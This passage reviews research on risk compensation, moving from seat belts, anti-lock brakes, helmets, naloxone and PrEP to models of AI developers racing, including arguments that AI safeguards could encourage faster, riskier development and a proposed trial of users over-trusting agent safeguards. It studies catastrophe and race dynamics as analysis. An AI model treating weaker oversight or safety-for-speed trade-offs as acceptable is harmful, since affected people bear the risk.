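If the benefit is *B(x) = −1/x*, the condition gives x³ = 1/(2aL). The driver speeds up by 26 percent, and the chance of an accident falls by about 21 percent instead of 50. This benefit function describes a driver whose only reason to speed up is to arrive sooner, because the time a fixed journey takes is proportional to 1/x.

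| Benefit of speed | Change in speed | Change in accident probability | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +100% | +100% | 300% |
| Logarithmic | +41% | none | 100% |
| −1/x | +26% | −21% | 59% |
| Speed cannot change | none | −50% | 0% |

The result depends on how quickly the benefit of extra risk diminishes. When a driver's speed doubles, the value of one more kilometre per hour stays the same in the linear version, halves in the logarithmic one and falls to a quarter with −1/x. More generally, if the value of a little extra speed is proportional to 1/xᵏ, halving *a* multiplies the chance of an accident by (½) raised to the power (k−1)/(k+1). With k = 5, the chance falls by 37 percent, which is most of the reduction the engineers promised.

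Wilde's theory corresponds to the logarithmic row. An economist would expect that row to apply only to people who happen to have those preferences, while Wilde thought it described everyone in the long run.

None of these drivers is making a mistake. Even in the linear version, where accidents double, the driver values the time saved or the thrill more than the added danger. The driver may therefore consider the result an improvement, even though a regulator who counts only harm will call it a backfire.

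In this model, seat belts are worse for pedestrians. A seat belt reduces the harm a crash does to the wearer but doesn't make a crash less likely, so it lowers *L* without changing *a*. If it halves *L*, the driver speeds up as much as if *a* had halved, since only the product of *a* and *L* affects the choice of speed. With the −1/x benefit, the driver's own expected loss falls by 21 percent, but the number of accidents rises by 59 percent, and the belt doesn't protect people outside the car. Real drivers probably respond much less than this. Still, if belts do make people careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are a good place to look for evidence.

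### Did belted drivers kill more pedestrians?

Peltzman tested his theory on the US government's 1960s standards for new cars, which included seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Using records from 1947 to 1972, he estimated how deaths before the standards had depended on income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers, and projected those relationships forward. Actual deaths were no lower than the projection. More pedestrians were dying, and accidents that damaged property had increased. Peltzman was most confident of his conclusion that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023), which amounts to an offset of 100 percent. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a policy study from the same year, described the evidence more mildly, as consistent with some increase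 in risk-taking.

A projection like this cannot separate the effects of regulation from those of everything else that changed after the standards came in, and other researchers soon criticized it. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, examined the assumptions, model and data, and judged the conclusions unwarranted. Robertson also cited data Peltzman had not considered, which supported the view that the standards reduced deaths. When Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data, the complete offset disappeared and little or no sign of compensation remained. Crandall and Graham, who extended the records to 1981, found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Randall Kroszner, a colleague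 of Peltzman's, writes in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* that Peltzman accepted criticisms of how he used the data in the paper, and that seat belts did save lives.

Better data on individual crashes would not have settled the argument. Crash tests measure how well a belt protects a dummy, and dummies don't choose how to drive. Police reports cover real drivers, but only the ones who crashed. Maheshri and Winston show why this matters by splitting the risk into two parts:

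chance of dying = chance of crashing × chance of dying in a crash

Suppose crash tests show that a seat belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 45 percent, but belted drivers crash 20 percent more often. The overall chance of dying then falls by only 34 percent, because 0.55 × 1.2 = 0.66. A researcher who had only crash reports would still measure a 45 percent reduction, the same as in the crash tests, and would see no evidence that belted drivers take more risks.

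Statewide death totals avoid this problem because they include deaths from any crashes that compensation causes. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used these totals and surveys of belt use from the 50 states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997, as states passed belt laws at different times. People tend to buckle up when the roads are dangerous, so a simple comparison of belt use with deaths would have made belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav therefore relied on the changes in belt use that the laws caused. A law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop drivers for not wearing one, and by about 11 points if police could only add a fine after stopping them for something else.

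Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Cohen and Einav could reproduce some of the earlier findings that drivers take more risks when belted, but only by ignoring people's tendency to wear belts more when driving is more dangerous.

Their estimate still doesn't rule out that some drivers take more risks when they wear belts. They calculated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected 5,536. One possible reason for the gap is that belts protect people less well on real roads than in laboratories. Some drivers may also have taken extra risks that killed only themselves or their passengers, and a test based on pedestrian deaths would miss those cases.

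Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop unbelted drivers cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent, and most versions of the analysis again showed no effect on deaths outside them. But when the researchers gave populous states more weight, three of four versions linked a switch to stricter enforcement with more deaths among people outside cars.

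Researchers who do find compensation usually find a modest amount. Evans and Graham, whose work Vrolix summarises, estimated that American belt laws cut deaths inside cars by about 8 percent. In states with the weaker kind of enforcement, they also found 8.7 percent more deaths among pedestrians and 14.3 percent more among cyclists. These percentages are larger, but they apply to far fewer deaths. In Cohen and Einav's data, roughly 35,000 people a year died inside cars and 5,000 outside. An 8 percent fall in deaths inside cars would save 2,800 people, and a 10 percent rise in deaths outside would kill 500, offsetting about 18 percent of the benefit.

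Individual drivers can change how they drive when they wear a seat belt, even if national totals barely change. In one experiment, people who had driven a go-kart without a belt sped up once they put one on. In another, Dutch drivers who normally went without belts had to wear them on a 105-kilometre motorway route, and they drove faster. A follow-up found that new wearers were still driving faster and were more inclined to follow other cars closely.

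### Brakes that drivers could feel

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They provide the strongest case for risk compensation on the road, largely because a trial in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without them. Without random assignment, comparing owners would be unreliable, because cautious people may be more likely to buy safe cars. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports accident data from 1981 to 1983 and observations of driving from 1985 and 1986.

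The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, although the difference could easily have been chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced others to act suddenly to avoid a collision. The researchers identified inattention from feeling safer as one cause. One taxi fleet doesn't have many serious crashes, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. But the changes in driving style are consistent with the accident figures, and taxi drivers in Oslo with anti-lock brakes also followed the car in front at 2.2 seconds instead of 2.8, which is 13 metres closer at 80 kilometres per hour.

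Some of the disappointing results for anti-lock brakes had causes other than careless driving. In five American states, cars with these brakes were 32 percent less likely to run into the car ahead on a wet road and 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops quickly is a hazard to a following car that can't, even if both drivers behave as before. The results on dry roads were a better hint that drivers compensated by taking more risks, since cars with anti-lock brakes were 23 percent more likely to hit a moving car in front.

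Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, has a much better reputation. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) pooled the published studies and found reductions of 38 to 75 percent in the crashes the system should prevent, such as rollovers. But the studies disagreed widely, and the meta-analysis could not rule out that careful drivers had bought the system first or that owners had gradually grown bolder.

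The usual method may even make less careful driving look like a benefit of stability control. Researchers seldom know how far each car travelled, so they compare rollovers with a kind of crash that stability control should not affect, often rear-end collisions. Suppose a group of cars without the system has 100 rollovers and 100 rear-end collisions. A similar group with the system has 50 rollovers, but its drivers have become less careful and have 125 rear-end collisions. The ratio of rollovers to rear-end collisions has dropped from 1 to 0.4, so researchers would calculate a 60 percent reduction in rollovers. The true reduction is 50 percent, and total crashes have fallen by only 12.5 percent. Counting only the cars that were hit from behind would remove much of this error, but many of the studies don't make clear which cars they include.

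### Cyclists mostly do not compensate for helmets

Opponents of compulsory cycle helmets often argue that helmets lead cyclists to take more risks. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) searched for every peer-reviewed test of this idea and found 23 studies. Eighteen did not support it, three had mixed results, and two supported it.

Both supporting studies came from the same British laboratory. In one, a researcher cycled with and without a helmet and measured how closely motorists overtook. In the other, researchers measured risk-taking by volunteers' willingness to keep inflating a balloon on a computer screen. The researchers did not observe a cyclist riding more dangerously in either study.

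The count of 18 to 2 somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because most of the 18 studies could not have detected risk compensation. Ten of the 23 studies found that people wearing helmets behaved more safely than people without them, but this may be only because careful people are more likely to wear helmets. Only three studies compared the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and the reviewers judged that none of the three supported risk compensation.

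That judgement rests on a strict definition. In one of the three, Norwegian cyclists who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while those not used to helmets rode no differently. The reviewers did not count this as support, because slowing down without protection doesn't prove that anyone speeds up with it. Their logic is right, but the regular wearers were evidently treating the helmet as a reason to ride faster. Perhaps they had picked up the habit gradually, which a single session with a borrowed helmet would not reveal.

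### Overdoses and HIV

Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses. Since the late 1990s, American health programmes have given it to drug users and their friends, and some doctors and politicians fear that this encourages more dangerous drug use. Kerensky and Walley (2017), in *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits*, found no clear evidence of this in the studies that had looked for it among heroin users. Massachusetts communities that ran such programmes had lower overdose death rates than those that did not. Kerensky and Walley suggest that naloxone is unlikely to encourage risk-taking because it causes withdrawal, which people who use opioids dread.

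In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared American states before and after each passed a law to widen access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Opioid-related emergency visits and thefts went up, and deaths did not fall overall.

The two sides partly measured different things. A programme in Massachusetts gave kits and training to people likely to witness an overdose, whereas a state law may change little until pharmacies and charities act on it. Emergency visits could also rise because people who would have died at home now live long enough to reach a hospital. The increase in thefts is harder to attribute to something other than riskier drug use, although fentanyl, a far stronger opioid, was spreading during the same years and could have affected both crime and deaths. The evidence that naloxone saves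 the person who receives it is much stronger than the evidence on either side about how it changes drug use.

The debate over preexposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug that prevents HIV infection, is about whether people who take it use condoms less. In several randomised trials, participants did not report taking more sexual risks (Jackson, McCoy and White, 2023, *A Decade of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)*). But placebo-controlled trials are badly suited to this question, because participants don't know whether they are protected. Outside trials, one study of men who have sex with men linked PrEP with less condom use, but not with more partners. Findings on other sexually transmitted infections, which PrEP does not prevent, are inconsistent.

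Even a large change in behaviour might undo less of a precaution's benefit than critics expect. In *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation*, Jenness, Sharma and colleagues (2017) simulated ten years of HIV transmission among American men who have sex with men. If nobody on PrEP changed their behaviour, the drug prevented 33.3 percent of infections. In the worst case, every man with a prescription gave up condoms completely, including the fifth who never took the pills. PrEP still prevented 25.4 percent of infections, so the change in behaviour cancelled about 24 percent of the drug's benefit.

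When only the men who took their pills fairly reliably gave up condoms, the share of infections prevented rose slightly, to 33.9 percent. This was because their behaviour put more of their partners at risk, which made those partners eligible for PrEP, and in the model 40 percent of eligible men took it. The gain could disappear in a city with long waiting lists. The men on PrEP also faced about 8 percent more risk per exposure than if they had kept using condoms, so a measure can prevent slightly more infections across a population even when its users are less well protected.

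Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019), in *Give PrEP a chance*, object to the whole debate. Critics raised the same fear about the contraceptive pill, syphilis treatment and needle exchanges, but they find no evidence that changes in behaviour undermined the effectiveness of any of these measures. They suspect that the debate persists because of moral disapproval of sex. They also list benefits that a count of infections leaves out, such as less fear and a better sex life. These benefits belong in *B(x)* in the speed model, and a fair account of any compensation has to include them.

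### When compensation is likely

Vrolix sets out a checklist by the road safety researcher James Hedlund. People are unlikely to compensate for a measure if they don't notice it, if it doesn't affect them, if they have no motive to change their behaviour, or if somebody tightly controls what they do. The same follows from the speed model: a driver who doesn't know that *a* has fallen will not change speed, one who gains little from speed will change it only slightly, and one whose car has a limiter cannot go beyond the limit. In all these cases, most of the measure's benefit remains.

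Rune Elvik, another traffic researcher, added that drivers should compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that soften them. Drivers feel better brakes every time they press the pedal, but a seat belt gives no such feedback until a crash. This would explain why the evidence looks so much worse for anti-lock brakes than for seat belts. Munich's taxi drivers also had a good reason to hurry and plenty of freedom to do so. Airbags don't fit the feedback explanation well, because they give no feedback before a crash either, yet Maheshri and Winston cite their own earlier finding that riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early models.

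### Do labels and warnings make people less careful?

A warning meant to make people more careful can also lead them to assume that anything without a warning is safe. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this the *implied truth effect* after testing what happens when fact-checkers label only some false headlines.

Readers are partly right to trust unlabelled headlines more. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers label 30 of the 50 false ones. Only 20 of the remaining 70 are false, so an unlabelled headline is more trustworthy than before. If the fact-checkers had time to label only five, 45 of the remaining 95 would be false, and the lack of a label would mean almost nothing. Readers go wrong when they greatly overestimate how much has been checked.

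In one of the experiments, about 1,600 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any labels, they were willing to share about 30 percent of the false ones. When some false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16 percent of those, but 36 percent of the false headlines without one. If those rates stayed the same however many false headlines were labelled, warnings would reduce the sharing of false news only if fact-checkers labelled more than about 30 percent of it. When some true headlines also carried a "verified" label, readers could no longer assume that an unlabelled headline had passed a check, and the extra sharing of unlabelled false headlines disappeared.

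A chatbot that attaches a caution to some of its answers could create the same impression about the rest. Most experiments with AI users, however, have tested whether a warning reduces reliance on the answer that carries it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered difficult questions, saw advice from a language model and then answered again. Some saw a disclaimer, and others saw highlighting where the model was uncertain. Such measures reduced people's reliance on bad advice, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

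People may also pay less attention without deciding to take a risk. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output. The survey can't show whether one caused the other, and people are poor judges of their own effort. A 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy clinics measured performance directly. After the clinics introduced an AI system that spots polyps, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before. The doctors may have searched less carefully, but the study was observational, and the patients or the workload could also have changed.

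Experiments on adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a set distance from the car in front, show how this kind of inattention can become dangerous. In a study that Vrolix describes, the system failed and did not brake for the car ahead, and four of 12 drivers ran into it. In another, 18 drivers on a test track had to brake when the car ahead braked. They braked within a safe time about a third less often with the system on. Even drivers who knew the system's limits braked too late, in a simulator, for a stationary queue that it could not detect.

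These experiments were small, and drivers may have been less careful than they would be on a road because a crash in a simulator can't kill them. Automation can also prevent more accidents than inattention causes. Maheshri and Winston think there is credible evidence that even limited automated safety features reduce deaths, but they warn regulators against requiring them based on inflated estimates.

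There is much less evidence about the safeguards in AI models themselves. Many users could offset these safeguards by being less careful, since skipping a check saves time and often nobody stops them from approving an AI agent's next action unread. But studies of whether people rely too heavily on an answer don't measure whether they would give an agent access to their bank account because they believe a filter will catch its mistakes. Researchers could test this with a trial like Munich's, randomly assigning people to agents with or without a working safeguard and separately varying whether they are told that one is present. They could then record which permissions people grant, how often they check the work, and how much damage the agents do.

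## Can safer AI lead developers to take larger risks?

Some drivers go faster when they know they have better brakes. A company that finds a better way to control its AI models might likewise build more powerful ones, or build them sooner, even if no regulator is involved. Unlike most drivers, AI developers are competing with each other, and a serious failure could harm millions of people who have no say in the pace of development.

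### The argument that safeguards make the first failure worse

Some philosophers have argued that safety measures could be dangerous even when they work. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) compares AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling, so giving it to her may mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

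Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI system will sooner or later cause a disaster, which the philosophers define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. If we add safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

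The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that almost nobody will accept. But they find the argument surprisingly hard to refute. They don't apply it to precautions in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't obviously make later instruments more dangerous.

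Suppose the loss from a failure equals the square of the AI system's power. Without a safeguard, the system fails at power level 4 and the loss is 16. With the safeguard, developers continue to level 10, where a failure causes a loss of 100. If failure is certain either way, the safeguard makes the loss more than six times as large. To reduce the expected loss, it would have to cut the chance of failure by more than 84 percent. That threshold would be 60 percent if the loss were proportional to power, and 94 percent if it grew with the cube of power. With the squared loss, the threshold would be 36 percent if the safeguard postponed failure only to level 5.

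These sums count only the first failure. Suppose developers carry on after the failure at level 4 and have another at level 10. The total loss without the safeguard is then 116, compared with 100 with it, so the safeguard is worth having. But the small disaster might frighten people into preventing the large one. If *q* is the chance that the large one happens anyway, the expected loss without the safeguard is 16 + 100*q*, which is below 100 only if *q* is below 84 percent. On these figures, the safeguard backfires only if a small disaster would make the large one more than 16 percent less likely. That may well be true, but it depends on how governments and companies respond to small disasters.

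Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies. An optimist may say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Others may say that people might learn from the first failure, that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe, or that a catastrophe might be coming anyway, in which case we should at least prevent the smaller disasters on the way. Another reply is to limit the damage from a failure instead of trying to prevent it.

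The philosophers doubt that any of these is enough. Safety depends on programmers, regulators and off switches, none of which can be perfectly reliable. Each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI became equally good at protecting people and harming them, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief lapse would do more damage the more powerful AI had become. They add that seemingly safe AI may attract more funding, which could make a catastrophe happen sooner.

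Their position is weakest on safeguards that limit damage, as they partly concede. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber go higher, but she could also grab one as she fell and be less badly hurt. In the numerical example, a safeguard that kept the loss below 16 at level 10 would be worth having even if failure remained certain. Restricting an AI system's access to things like bank accounts or power grids could limit damage in this way.

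### Is failure inevitable?

If a disaster has a fixed chance of happening each year, it will happen eventually. At 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 37 percent, and that chance keeps falling towards zero over longer periods. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the chance of ever having a disaster is only about 2 percent. A disaster is therefore inevitable only if the yearly chance stops falling or falls too slowly.

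The point about unreliable people and off switches suggests that the danger can't fall below some minimum. That seems plausible, but the minimum could be very low. At one in 10,000 a year, the chance of a disaster within a century is about 1 percent. Even with a minimum, failure is certain only if people keep taking the risk for ever. The climber could stop at a ledge, and developers might likewise stop at a level of AI power they know how to control.

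A safeguard can still backfire even if failure isn't certain, but the third premise depends on developers having a reason to use the extra safety to take larger risks. If they would have built the same systems at the same speed anyway, better safeguards would make those systems safer. Competition may give developers a reason to take those risks.

### Why rivals may speed up when the danger falls

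In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of an AI race. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, firms differ in how quickly they could develop AI without precautions, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. A firm that gives up more safety is more likely to win, which encourages its competitors to do the same.

The political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors have developed similar models of the trade-off between safety and performance, including in races between countries. In a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, players who wait can learn more about a risky technology. In 2024, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied how much players invest in safety when they are unsure how capable the others are. Like the drivers in Peltzman's theory, a player with a better safety technique can use it to be safer, go faster,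 or do some of both.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse when firms would choose speed. In their model, two firms decide at every moment how fast to improve their AI, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster can strike only when at least one firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge. It can then come at any time, and would end both firms' profits for good. The firms care about those lost profits but not about harm to anyone else.

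Both firms can race at full speed, or they can *pace* themselves by staying level with safety knowledge. Either pattern is stable if neither firm could gain by departing from it alone. In the simplest version, disasters arrive at a constant rate λ, called the hazard, whenever AI is ahead of safety. The other quantities are:

- *g*, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed
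- α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits
- β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them

| Hazard λ | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per period. The two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of its initial profit rate and racing is worth 0.34, so the firms can sustain pacing.

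Suppose a better safeguard halves the hazard to 0.45. Racing is now worth 0.41, slightly more than pacing, so either firm would gain by breaking away. The chance of disaster, which was zero while the firms paced themselves, rises to 36 percent in the first period of racing and 59 percent by the end of the second. The safeguard has increased the risk, and the firms' expected profits have risen by only about 2 percent. If the firms had been racing all along, the same safeguard would have cut the first-period risk from 59 to 36 percent.

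Faster progress in safety research has the opposite effect. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a firm that stays level with safety knowledge can move faster, so it gives up less by not racing. As a result, the lower cutoff falls to 0.4, and the firms can sustain pacing even at a hazard of 0.45. A discovery that makes uncontrolled AI less likely to cause a disaster may therefore encourage a race, while a lasting increase in how quickly researchers learn to control AI may discourage one.

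Secrecy makes restraint more fragile. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not notice at once when a company stops holding back. With the original figures and a hazard of 0.9, pacing survives if rivals discover each firm's new capabilities within about 0.6 of a period. If a safeguard lowered the hazard to 0.6, rivals would have to discover them about seven times sooner, even though the hazard would still be above the cutoff.

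A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that the danger comes from developing more advanced AI rather than from using it, and that a firm that stops development can't restart. If firms can see each other stop, none continues past the point where another step would add proportionally less to its profits than to the risk of disaster.

Suppose a firm's profit is proportional to its technology level *T*, and the hazard of disaster at that level is *aT*. Firms keep advancing until the proportional gain in profit from one more step, 1/*T*, equals the hazard, so they stop at *T* = 1/√*a*. If a safeguard halves *a*, they advance 41 percent further, and the total chance of disaster stays at 39 percent. But disasters tend to happen when AI is more powerful, so if the public's loss grows with the square of power, the expected loss doubles.

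### How much of the benefit would a race cancel?

These examples show how a safeguard could backfire, but not how large the effect would be in practice. The economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each uses a fixed 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company wipes out the value of all three.

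The reason to slow down is that safety researchers get more time. Gan measures the benefit as the fall in *cumulative hazard*, *H*, for each month of delay (the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H, so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an *H* of 1.39). A racing company will accept another month of delay only if it lowers *H* by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier finish helps a company win, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, *r* = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the delay must lower *H* by about 0.083. If one rule slowed all three equally, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough, because no company would fall behind a rival. Of the difference, 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, and the other 0.005 comes from each company counting only a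 third of the hazard it creates.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is largely an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set κ so that racing companies would choose to spend 50 percent. We therefore can't use the model to determine whether companies are racing, or how dangerous a race would be. It is more useful for estimating how companies that are already racing would respond to a change, such as more productive safety research.

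| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies kept their old pace | Spending on capability after they adjust | Risk after they adjust | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times baseline | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times baseline | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times baseline | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The companies speed up, but at least about two-thirds of the benefit remains. In the last row, they reach the 95 percent limit on capability spending, which keeps the offset from growing further.

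*Less* productive safety research also makes companies go faster. When its productivity falls to three-quarters of the baseline, they spend the full 95 percent on capability and the risk rises to 89 percent. Delay is useful only if researchers learn something in the extra time, so companies have little reason to wait when research achieves little. Anyone who argued for holding back safety research to slow the race would have to explain why companies wouldn't speed up instead.

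Gan finds a moderate offset, while Fudenberg and Koh's model allows a severe backfire, mainly because the companies start from different positions. Gan's companies are already racing, so there is no restraint between them for a safeguard to remove. Fudenberg and Koh's companies may be holding back only because each fears a disaster if both race, and a safeguard can remove that fear. The danger of a backfire may therefore be greatest when companies have begun to slow down together.

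### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that its controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

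The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from finishing early. The accord could still make AI safer if audits led companies to do more safety research. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the share used for capability would rise from 50 to 75 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. Making the four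 commitments law wouldn't close that gap, since they don't cover speed.

That calculation probably overstates how much companies would speed up. Spending 25 percent on safety and 75 percent on capability leaves nothing for serving customers. This is possible in the model because it omits the income companies earn before the race ends, but a real company that stopped serving customers would soon have trouble paying for its chips. Gan also considers a smaller increase in safety spending, to 10 percent. Companies then spend 59 percent on capability, and the risk falls to 67.5 percent.

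The model also doesn't cover how well the audits would work. An auditor could slow a company down by finding a dangerous fault and persuading the company to delay a release, whatever the accord leaves out. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether this happens.

### When safety research also makes AI more capable

Some AI safety research also makes AI more capable, much as chalk makes climbers safer but is mainly used to help them climb. Safety researchers helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, partly to make it do what people want, and those methods also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. Cappelen and colleagues quote the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks as saying that safety and general capabilities are often "hard to disentangle".

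In 2022, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that researchers consider how their work affects both safety and capability, and aim to improve safety relative to capability. Measuring the two separately has proved difficult. Ren and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety tests rise closely with general capability, so a better score may only mean that the model is more capable. This makes it harder to tell which projects mainly improve safety, though it doesn't show that safety research speeds up AI development.

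Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much acceleration would cancel a safety gain. Suppose a new method would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent if the pace of development stayed the same, a fall of 0.1 in cumulative hazard. At the racing pace, finishing a month earlier adds about 0.083 to cumulative hazard, so the gain would disappear if the method also shortened the 18-month period by about 1.2 months.

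A safety method can also spread more widely if it makes AI more capable, because companies have a commercial reason to adopt methods that improve their products and may ignore those that only add to their costs. A fair comparison would include both how many more companies use the method and how much faster they all develop AI.

### A race between online volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The race is based on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han and others, 2019), in which developers who ignore safety go faster but may suffer a setback that harms only themselves.

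The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing against another. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved the player forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved the player forward one and a half.

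Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. A game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

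Anyone who won or tied could then lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of this loss was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on their group.

The table gives the average number of points for a player who makes the same choice in every round, against a rival who does the same.

| Player | Rival | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
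|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, unsafe development gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. When it is 60 or 90 percent, a player limited to safe and unsafe development does best by copying the rival. The game therefore resembles Fudenberg and Koh's race, where firms can hold back together only if the danger is high enough.

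From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose the safe option more often at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

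The higher figure for the 10 percent group is the only sign that people took more risks when the danger was lower, and it isn't strong evidence. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe choices was barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and it was not significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to gamble.

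Even if the difference is real, the offset was small. With unchanged behaviour, lowering the maximum from 60 to 10 percent would have cut the average risk of a setback from about 33.5 to 5.6 percent. With the extra unsafe choices, the risk fell to 6.4 percent instead, so those choices offset only about 3 percent of the reduction. People made so many unsafe choices at the higher levels that they had less room to make more when the danger fell.

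The rival's most recent choice seemed to matter more than the level of risk. The odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose unsafe as after the rival chose safe.

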